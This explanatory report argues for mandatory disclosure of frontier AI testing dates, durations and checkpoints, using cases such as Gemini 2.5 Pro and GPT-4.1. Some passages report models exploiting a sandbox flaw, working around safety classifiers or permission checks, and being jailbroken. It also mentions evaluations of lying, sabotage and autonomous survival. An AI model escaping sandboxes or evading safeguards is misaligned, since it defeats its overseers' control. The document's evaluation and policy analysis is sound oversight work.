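# Mandatory disclosure of testing duration and evaluation dates for frontier AI models

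## How frontier models are tested before release, and what the time is used for

A proposed rule on mandatory disclosure of testing duration and evaluation dates would require companies that build the most capable AI models to publish when they tested a model before release, how long the testing took and which version the testers had. The concern is that competition pushes developers to rush testing, and that outsiders usually cannot tell when they have.

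The rule would apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Before a launch, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what people can make it do despite its safeguards. One evaluation might check whether the model can guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen, and another might check whether it lies about having finished a task. Company staff run most evaluations. Outside bodies run some, often METR (a research non-profit), Apollo Research, or the British government's AI Security Institute.

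### From training to launch

Developers start testing a model before its training ends. They first train it on a vast body of text, then put it through post-training, which turns it into an assistant with particular habits and limits. Along the way they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls them snapshots. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and test results, and Anthropic publishes one with each release. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under two sets of safeguards), the company generally evaluates several snapshots during training. It then makes its final judgement on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship, while also considering the trend across the earlier snapshots.

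Some of these tests are quick because software sets the tasks and scores the answers, but others depend on people. In one test of Mythos 5.1, five PhD-level biologists, working with experts in the use of language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent specialists then marked the results. More computing power does little to shorten the time needed for recruiting, scheduling and grading. Anthropic counts uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it, among its "high-effort" investigations, and sometimes omits them when a model does not advance the frontier.

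A low score on a test can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers try many prompts, give the model tools, build scaffolding (software that lets it plan and act over many steps) or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). A model that refuses dangerous requests also looks less capable than it is, so developers keep a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of the biology scores it reports for Mythos 5.1 and for most of the expert red teaming, in which specialists try to extract harmful help. This is easy to miss because Anthropic's summary a few pages earlier attributes "all the evaluations in this section" to the final snapshot.

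The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes two stages of internal testing, first of what the model can do and then of whether its safeguards hold, and says that external evaluators can support both. The independence of these evaluators varies. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and tokens, the units of text used to meter model use. But METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. An evaluator in that position may not be free to publish how many days it had, which is one reason to place the duty to disclose on the developer.

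Developers then fix the problems that testing finds, which changes the model being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes this process. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behaviour of its own, before staff could use it internally. Internal and external testers then looked for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards), and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. To check the fixes, it retested the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Each round of fixing and retesting takes time, but a developer that skips the final retest has results only for an earlier version of the model.

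The interpretation period is the time between the last test result and the decision to release, when someone has to read the results and decide what to do. This can take real work. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic had to establish how serious this was, and rated it low severity. If the report had arrived on the morning of the launch, Anthropic could have done little with it except publish it.

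"Before release" needs a definition, because developers may launch a model in steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, the day a small group of trusted partners got the model at the US government's request, with general availability to follow "in the coming weeks".

### What more time makes possible

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out what external evaluators can do with different amounts of time. They drew on published evaluation reports, existing standards and conversations with experts. They did not measure how many more problems testers find with each extra day, so their results are best read as informed judgement.

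By their account, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and attacks, use existing tools and run public benchmarks. They usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one, build scaffolding for the specific model or re-run a test that failed. They therefore produce only a rough assessment of the model, with low confidence.

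The low end of that range, a few days, is sometimes too short to support any conclusion. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the Substack writer miclchen that was drafted with an AI model and then spot-checked, quotes an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received two checkpoints shortly before the February 2026 launch. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

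METR could do more with Mythos 5.1, which it had access to for ten business days. It ran a few of its own tasks, including a research-and-report exercise and a contest to train a small language model quickly. But its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called the assessment preliminary and concluded that the model was "likely unable" to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It did not attribute its caution to limited time, but an evaluator with little time to build tests has to rely more on what the developer supplies.

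With about 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to be able to design their own methods, debug them and repeat the runs often enough to get statistically meaningful results. Evaluators should then miss fewer dangerous abilities. They should also raise fewer false alarms, which gives developers their own reason to want longer tests.

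Models behave differently from one run to the next, so testers need many runs to estimate a success rate well. If the true rate is p, the standard error after n independent runs is √(p(1−p)/n). For a true rate of 10 per cent, that is about 7 percentage points after 20 runs and about 2 after 200. Rare behaviour takes many more runs to detect. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. A tester needs roughly 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once.

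Computers can do those runs in parallel, so doing many of them mainly raises the cost rather than the testing time. Finding bugs in the set-up, fixing them and reading the results take days. Ordinary use of a model also adds evidence that a test suite cannot replace. Anthropic judged its evidence on Mythos 5.1's alignment somewhat weaker than its evidence on the older Mythos 5, because its staff had used the new model less.

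I would be wrong, then, to treat a count of days as a measure of quality.

Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so longer access means more expert hours, but a large team may do in one week what a small one does in three. Their categories are also close together, since three weeks is only five working days shorter than 20 business days. The time evaluators need also depends on what they can access. Those who can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, need fewer samples for a firm result. Background documents are of little use to a team that has no time to read them.

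How much a model differs from earlier ones matters at least as much. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had already studied GPT-5 and concluded that small steps beyond that model were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It therefore mainly had to establish that the new model was such a step. Evaluators can't rely on earlier conclusions in this way when a model has a new design or is much more capable than its predecessors.

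Long testing windows take staff time and delay launches, and they can also make the results less relevant to the released model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release, so the version evaluators received may differ too much from the one the public gets. Starting later gives evaluators a version closer to the released one but less time to study it. A developer can reduce this problem by starting early and repeating the important tests on the release candidate, but readers of the test results need to know whether it did.

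### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The public argument about testing time owes much to one newspaper story. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had slashed the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers now got less than a week, and that one of them called the change reckless. These accounts all retell the Financial Times story, so they amount to one piece of evidence, based on mostly unnamed sources.

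Those sources described compressed testing, in which a developer cuts testing short to meet a launch date and drops planned tests, rushes them or runs them on an early checkpoint. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse such as making biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also tested checkpoints that it then developed further, which a former member of its technical staff called bad practice.

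OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI noted that no standard required fine-tuning, and said that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

The point about automation is partly fair. Software can run a fixed set of questions in a fraction of the time people once needed, so a fall from months to days overstates the loss if much of the old testing was of that kind. Automation helps less with expert red teaming or building a new test. The claim about "nearly identical" checkpoints is harder to assess without knowing which checkpoint the testers had or what OpenAI changed afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained more broadly to the paper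 that no law obliged the companies to tell the public what their models could do.

These models are now several generations old, and California and the EU have since introduced rules. OpenAI's practice has also changed in at least one case. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

### The proposal, and what it leaves out

The disclosure proposal responds to both halves of that dispute, the length of the testing and the version tested. For each main round of evaluation, a developer would publish:

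- the dates on which it began and ended;
- its duration, meaning how long the testers actually worked;
- the checkpoint they tested, and how it relates to the released model.

Dates and duration are separate items because an evaluator may not work for the whole time it has access. The access window is the period in which an evaluator can use the model, and working time is the part of that period spent running and analysing tests. miclchen warns that, in the compiled figures, access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation. If the developer also gives the date of its decision, the dates show the length of the interpretation period. If the developer did not have to identify the checkpoint tested, it could truthfully report a month of testing on a model that it then altered.

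None of this sets a minimum testing time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, has written about a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI, in a post linked from The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. A developer that tested a new model for two days and published the fact would comply with a disclosure rule but break any serious minimum. Testing for six weeks and publishing nothing would meet the minimum but break the disclosure rule.

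The US executive order of 2 June 2026 is neither kind of rule. It lets companies choose to give the federal government early access to new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this access lasts up to 30 days, and that the order requires no safety testing and gives the government no veto over a launch.

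Legislators who want a minimum testing period have to choose its length, and a period that suits a new kind of model will be too long for a small update. Disclosure avoids that choice by letting readers judge whether a given period, such as nine days, was enough. This helps only if they also know what the testers did in that time.

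## GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other releases that came without timely safety documents

Between February and April 2025, OpenAI and Google launched three prominent products without same-day safety documents. The companies failed in different ways, though critics treated all three launches as a single retreat from transparency. OpenAI never wrote a system card for GPT-4.1. Its card for Deep Research and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro each came out about three weeks after launch, and Google's also left out when the safety tests took place. A rule requiring testing dates would help a lot with undated cards, somewhat with late ones, and very little with models that get no card.

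### Deep Research

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds, to its Pro subscribers in early February 2025. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 22 days after the launch according to TIME. OpenAI rated the tool a "medium" risk in all four areas it scored, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Medium was the highest rating at which the company's policy allowed a launch. Subscribers therefore had access to the tool for three weeks before they could read why OpenAI considered its risk acceptable.

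OpenAI stated in the card that it had tested rigorously before the launch, which may well be true. It also said the underlying model was an early version of o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released in full. In *We're in Deep Research*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the launch went strongly against the spirit of the promises AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

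### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, without publishing anything about safety testing.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and that a report was coming. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) write that they also asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, but the statement did not address this. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was experimental. She said that experimental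 releases put a model out in a limited way to collect feedback and that the card comes with the production launch, though a launch to every free user hardly seems limited.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. The card has seven numbered pages and a cover. It contains five automated safety scores, each given as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that covers abilities which could lead to severe harm, but gave no results from them. It did not mention outside testers. Google gave the exact identifier of the version it ran on performance benchmarks but no identifier for the safety tests, and said only that the safety tests took place "prior to release".

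Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might be holding back the results until the full release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his comments and Google's reply that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". Readers of the model card could not tell which of Bankston's explanations was right, though one line giving the start and end dates of the tests would have let them.

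Google replaced the card on 28 April with a 17-page version that included results on dangerous abilities and mentioned "third party external testers", without naming them. It updated the card again on 9 May. According to that version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google defines a critical capability level for each kind of severe harm, the point at which a model could pose a significant risk unless Google adds safeguards. It sets an alert threshold well below that level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out high-impact cyberattacks, and Google began testing more often and speeding up its safeguards in response.

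The evidence is mixed on when Google learned that its model had set off this alarm. If it knew before 25 March, it launched anyway (as its policy allowed) and kept the result from the public for weeks. If it found out afterwards, it had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people before finishing the tests for severe harm. The list of pre-release tests that the spokesperson gave on 2 April did not include the Frontier Safety tests, but the April card listed them among the evaluations that Google said it had run before release. In the May card, Google moved these tests to a separate section and dropped the words "prior to release" from the sentence about evaluations in general, though these changes could be ordinary editing.

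Google also wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, the models it develops before the next regular round of testing should stay below the critical levels. By this reasoning, Google could launch a model before testing it, and the outcome is consistent with that, since Gemini 2.5 crossed one alert threshold but no critical level. This is a respectable way to run a testing programme, but it differs from testing each model before launch, and readers are entitled to know which approach Google took.

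Some of the scores Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between April and May, although Google identified the model as the same. In April it reported that the model followed instructions safely 12.6 per cent better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. In May the figure was 4.3 per cent. The reported reduction in unsafe text answers rose from 3.6 to 7.0 per cent. Google explained that it had improved the tests and that readers should not compare the new figures with those in earlier cards. It presumably produced at least some of the May figures after the April card, when the model had been public for weeks. Without dates, outsiders cannot tell which results informed the launch and which came later.

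Google was more open about its testing of the revised model it released in May. It marked three of the four areas of severe harm "N/A" because it was relying on the March results, and it said it had repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests.

### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" argument

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers. The next day, its spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

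OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Results in Google's May card support this. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 83.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 66.3 per cent. On a benchmark of real programming problems, they scored 69.1 and 54.6 per cent. However, OpenAI did not release the reasoning models or their safety report until 16 April, so neither was public on the day GPT-4.1 came out.

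*Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that when CyberScoop asked for the policy behind the decision, OpenAI pointed to two documents. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for severe harms, applies to a release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not already address. In a 2023 governance post, it had reserved its effort for models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Both passages concern which models OpenAI should test or prioritise, not whether it should publish the results of any tests it ran on GPT-4.1.

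If a company has tested a model and found it acceptable, a weaker model is unlikely to be better at helping someone build a weapon. Google relied on similar reasoning when it carried results over from one Gemini version to the next. This reasoning works for abilities but much less well for safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to misuse.

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, set up GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-4o as a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Part of the difference came from the instructions, which SplxAI had originally written for GPT-4o. It got better results from GPT-4.1 after spending four to five hours on new ones. The test covered how well a chatbot keeps to its rules and did not cover severe risks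 such as bioweapons. Still, a business that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 without rewriting its instructions would have had the worse result, and Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI expected many businesses to do this because OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, thought GPT-4.1's improvements made a report more necessary, since a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. Kahn and Nolan compared it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had evaluated and found to pose certain risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a report outsiders could not tell whether its risks had crossed that level.

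The comparison with GPT-4o shows the weakness in OpenAI's position. If "frontier" means "as good as the best model available", a developer can exempt any model by releasing a better one, even if the exempted model is stronger than last year's best, which did get a system card. The developer also decides for itself which model is better. A fixed threshold, such as the amount of compute used in training, avoids both problems but has others.

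On 14 May OpenAI made GPT-4.1 available to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and its safety head, Heidecke, gave a fuller explanation. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety considerations were "substantial" but different from those of a frontier model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub the same day and promised to publish internal test results more often.

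The hub added to OpenAI's disclosures because a system card describes a model only at launch, while OpenAI meant to keep the hub up to date. But *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covered only four things: whether a model refuses forbidden requests, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it makes factual errors, and whether it obeys the right instructions when they conflict. None of these measures a dangerous ability such as hacking. OpenAI called the results a "subset" and told readers to consult the system cards for a more complete view, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. The page had a date for its last update, but its text gave no dates for the tests.

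### The lawmakers' letter and the Seoul commitments

On 29 August 2025, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, a cross-party group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international promise. Press reports counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, with "the exact timelines of their testing procedures". The last request is close to the disclosure rule this report covers, but it applies only to outside testers.

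The promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Google and OpenAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments were voluntary. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has four passages that bear on the dispute:

- In the introduction, the companies undertake to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and the uses for which a model is and is not suitable.
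- In paragraph I, they undertake to assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- In paragraph VII, they promise public transparency about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
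- In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

Google replied that it was keeping these commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's models go through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The statement was accurate, but Google also told TIME that it had given the AI Security Institute (AISI) the model only after releasing it on 25 March. Anyone who read the first statement alone would naturally have assumed that the institute had the model before release. Google named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME does not report when they had the model.

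The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman defended Google on the narrower ground that the companies had promised to report on their models' capabilities, but not to do so by launch day. He said the 2023 White House commitments did not promise this either. Others answered that a promise to inform the public implies informing it in time, and that a company wanting a grace period should have asked for one.

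Stein-Perlman is right about the wording. In the same document, the companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, but they set no deadline for reports on individual models. The lawmakers' reading better matches what the public would have expected in 2024, since a report on a model's limits is most useful to people deciding whether to use it.

The charge under paragraph I is also difficult to prove. Google said it had assessed the model before release, and the commitments recommend considering outside evaluations only where appropriate. They give a special place to a company's "home government", but Google's is the United States, so they did not oblige it to give the British institute early access. Even PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims only a breach of the spirit on this point.

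Their charge that Google explicitly breached paragraph VIII is much stronger. Fortune asked Google whether government institutes were involved, and Google did not answer. In the model cards and technical reports it published between April and June, Google did not name the outside testers or mention governments. Paragraph VIII also lacks paragraph VII's exception for commercial secrets. Google could argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and that it gave a magazine an explanation in August, five months after the launch. But if that counts as compliance, the promise required little. Stein-Perlman himself accepted, after others pressed him, that on balance Google had not fully complied.

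OpenAI has a fairly good defence over GPT-4.1 under the same text, which applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". GPT-4.1 trailed o3 by a wide margin. Companies could therefore do most of what critics objected to in 2025 without clearly violating the text they had signed.

### What a rule on dates would have changed

A rule in early 2025 requiring developers to add testing dates and the version tested to their system cards would not have affected GPT-4.1, which had no system card. A separate duty to publish dates for every frontier model would also have failed if OpenAI had been free to decide that GPT-4.1 was not one. Closing that gap requires a definition of covered models that does not depend on which model the developer considers its best. A duty to publish anything at all was missing in the case of Grok 4, which xAI released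 in July 2025. According to TIME, xAI had still published no safety report for it at the end of August.

For the late cards, the effect of a disclosure rule would have depended on when the dates were due. If the rule had let Google publish its testing dates with its card, they would have appeared on 16 April, after three weeks of public use. Requiring them at launch would have worked much better and added little burden, because a developer that has finished its tests already knows when they started and ended, even if it needs more time to write up the results. Google could have published half a page on 25 March and the full card later. If it had been unable to give an end date for its Frontier Safety tests, readers would have learned that these tests were unfinished. OpenAI could have done the same for Deep Research, whose testing it described as complete before the launch.

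Requiring the full report on launch day as well could defeat the rule's purpose, because a developer with a fixed launch date may shorten testing to make time to write the report. A short notice of testing dates creates far less of this pressure.

The dates would have helped most with the contents of Google's cards. They would have shown whether Google ran the severe-harm tests before or after 25 March, and which of the May figures came from later work. Had the rule covered outside testers, Google could not have mentioned the AI Security Institute's checks without revealing that they began after the release. (PauseAI UK, in *One year of PauseAI UK*, reports that Google did give the institute a later Gemini model before deployment.)

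According to TechCrunch, OpenAI drew criticism in December 2024 for a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it had deployed. Disclosing evaluation dates alone would not have exposed this mismatch.

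## How to work out testing time from the public record

Developers and evaluators already publish some testing dates, but in different places and forms. One system card gives two calendar dates, another gives a number of days, and a third gives only "several weeks". To work out how long an evaluator had with a model, a reader must collect these details, determine what each one measures and calculate the time, and the result is often only an upper limit.

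The compilation by miclchen is the easiest place to start. It covers 13 releases, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An AI model drafted it, so its figures need checking. The durations for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 match the developer's or evaluator's own documents, and METR's newsletter supports the one for GPT-4.5. The compilation's other figures, and the exact dates for GPT-5, come second-hand from miclchen's quotations and summaries of such documents.

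### Finding and counting the dates

A complete timeline would show when the evaluator first got access to the model, when it received the version it reported on, when it stopped testing, when it gave the developer its results, and when the developer released the model. I know of no release for which all five dates are public. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has three: first access, receipt of the final version, and delivery of preliminary results.

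In a system card, the entry for a particular evaluator is a better guide to which model version it tested than the general remarks above it. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, but a few lines later it wrote that METR had evaluated "earlier checkpoints". Readers who stopped at the first statement would think METR had tested the final launch candidates.

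Evaluators' reports sometimes have more detail, but their publication dates are a poor guide to when testing ended. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on GPT-4o dated 7 August 2024, 86 days after OpenAI launched the model.

Dates on system cards can be misleading too. OpenAI's web copy of the o3 card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before o3 came out, which cannot be right. Developers also revise cards after launch. OpenAI added a section of new test results to its GPT-5 card on 24 April 2026, more than eight months after the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log, which records a correction to health scores 19 days after publication. Without a log like that, a reader could easily mistake later testing for pre-release testing.

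A testing period can have several correct lengths, depending on how the days are counted. METR had access to o1-preview from 3 to 9 September 2024, according to miclchen, who subtracts one date from the other to get six days. Counting both the first and last days gives seven, five of them business days. The business-day counts below cover Monday to Friday and include the first day of access but not the day of release.

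### GPT-5

GPT-5 has one of the better records. By miclchen's account, METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on Friday 1 August. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August. From these dates:

- The time from first access to release was 28 calendar days.
- The access window was at most 20 business days (2 in the first week, 5 in each of the next three, and 3 in the week of the release).
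- METR had 17 business days up to and including the day it gave its first results.
- OpenAI then had three full business days, 4 to 6 August, before the launch.

Twenty days is a maximum because it is unclear whether METR still had access after it delivered its results. Seventeen is a better estimate of working time, though a little high, since METR presumably spent some of those days waiting or writing. It fits OpenAI's statement in the card that METR's work "spanned 3 weeks". Saying that METR tested GPT-5 for four weeks would confuse the access window with working time.

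Three business days is a short time to interpret the results, although METR may have raised problems before it sent them. METR was assessing whether GPT-5 could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage work inside the company, or survive on its own outside anyone's control. These risks arise while a company uses a model internally, so METR thought the launch was the wrong deadline for them. According to OpenAI's card, METR thought that if it had found a serious problem, the best time to act would have passed before it got access.

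METR's testing window was only one of several. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested versions of GPT-5 labelled "July 13" and "July 26". If those labels are checkpoint dates, SecureBio had the second version for at most 12 days before release, and METR's first checkpoint was older than both. Two other groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack the model. Microsoft's testers spent "several weeks". OpenAI gave no dates for the tests by Apollo Research or Pattern Labs, a security company.

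OpenAI reported that over 400 people did more than 5,000 hours of outside red teaming in total, or roughly 12 hours each. Few cards include hours of labour, but the figure is useful, and here it gives a rather different impression from a window of several weeks.

GPT-5's outside evaluation was probably not typical. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She said this access and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

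### "15 days" and "three weeks"

In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR said it did the work "over only three weeks", as quoted by Swan in *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*. METR added that more thorough evaluations would probably reveal further abilities or risks.

There are two ways to reconcile these. OpenAI may have counted business days, since three working weeks contain 15. Or it may have counted calendar days of active testing, in which case METR would have tested for a little over two weeks and spent the rest of the time on other work, such as setup or writing.

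Both parties' statements could be true, and the other dates do not settle whether METR had 15 business days or 15 calendar days. Swan reports that METR got access three weeks before the release on 16 April 2025, so on or about 26 March. There were 15 business days from then until the day before the launch, which favours business days. But OpenAI published its card with the model and included a summary of METR's findings, so METR must have finished at least some of its work earlier. If METR stopped after 15 calendar days, on about 9 April, it had 11 business days, about a quarter fewer than 15, and a week was left for writing up and review.

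The same ambiguity affects Claude Opus 4.5, but its release date helps resolve it. According to Anthropic's card, as quoted by miclchen, the UK AI Security Institute began testing on 13 November 2025 and tested for 8 days. Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November. Eight business days would have ended on launch day, so Anthropic probably meant calendar days. Testing would then have ended on about 20 November, after six business days.

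Sometimes combining two sources can show roughly when testing access began and ended. According to miclchen, METR had an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for 7 days. METR wrote in its newsletter that it received the checkpoint a week before release. Together, these suggest that METR had access more or less until the launch.

### When the checkpoint changes during testing

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025, is the best illustration of why the version matters as much as the dates. METR published this log of its work:

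- On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November it received a second one.
- On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was to be the final one.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected results from that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR wrote that this evaluation "took place over two weeks". The period from first access to the preliminary report was nine business days. But METR also explained that it had collected the results in its published report after the warning of 12 November, except where it clearly referred to an early checkpoint. The preliminary report therefore contained at most three days' worth of those results. Even if METR kept testing until the day before the launch, it had five business days to collect them.

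METR's work in that time included 385 runs on its two main sets of longer software tasks. It had used the earlier days to study the early checkpoint and to ask OpenAI how it had trained the model. It sent the questions on 5 November and got answers to the most important ones on 10 November. But "two weeks" would mislead a reader about how long METR spent producing its main results, and a reader could learn this only from the log.

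For GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, or eight calendar days (six business days). OpenAI said in the card that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released version. This is a good disclosure by the standards of the field because it gives start and end dates and warns that the tested and deployed versions differ, though it doesn't explain how.

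The safeguards can change as well as the model. Experts at the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final set-up worked. Dates for the institute's testing would not have revealed this, and OpenAI deserves some credit for including it in the card.

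### The published windows

The table lists the main published testing windows. A dash means the source in the last column does not give that detail. "About" marks a date calculated from a duration.

| Model | Evaluator | First access | End of work | Release | Checkpoint tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Outside red teamers | Early March 2024 | Late June 2024 | 13 May 2024 | Various snapshots | miclchen |
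| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | About 20 February 2025 | About 27 February 2025 (7 days' access) | 27 February 2025 | Earlier checkpoint | METR; miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | About 26 March 2025 | – ("15 days" or "three weeks" of work) | 16 April 2025 | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI; Swan |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 (preliminary results) | 7 August 2025 | – | miclchen |
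| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 September 2025 | – | 29 September 2025 | Early snapshot | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 14 November 2025 (preliminary report) | 19 November 2025 | Early checkpoint, then the final one | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 November 2025 | About 20 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | – | – (3 working days) | 5 February 2026 | – | miclchen |
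| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | – (no formal assessment) | 5 February 2026 | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
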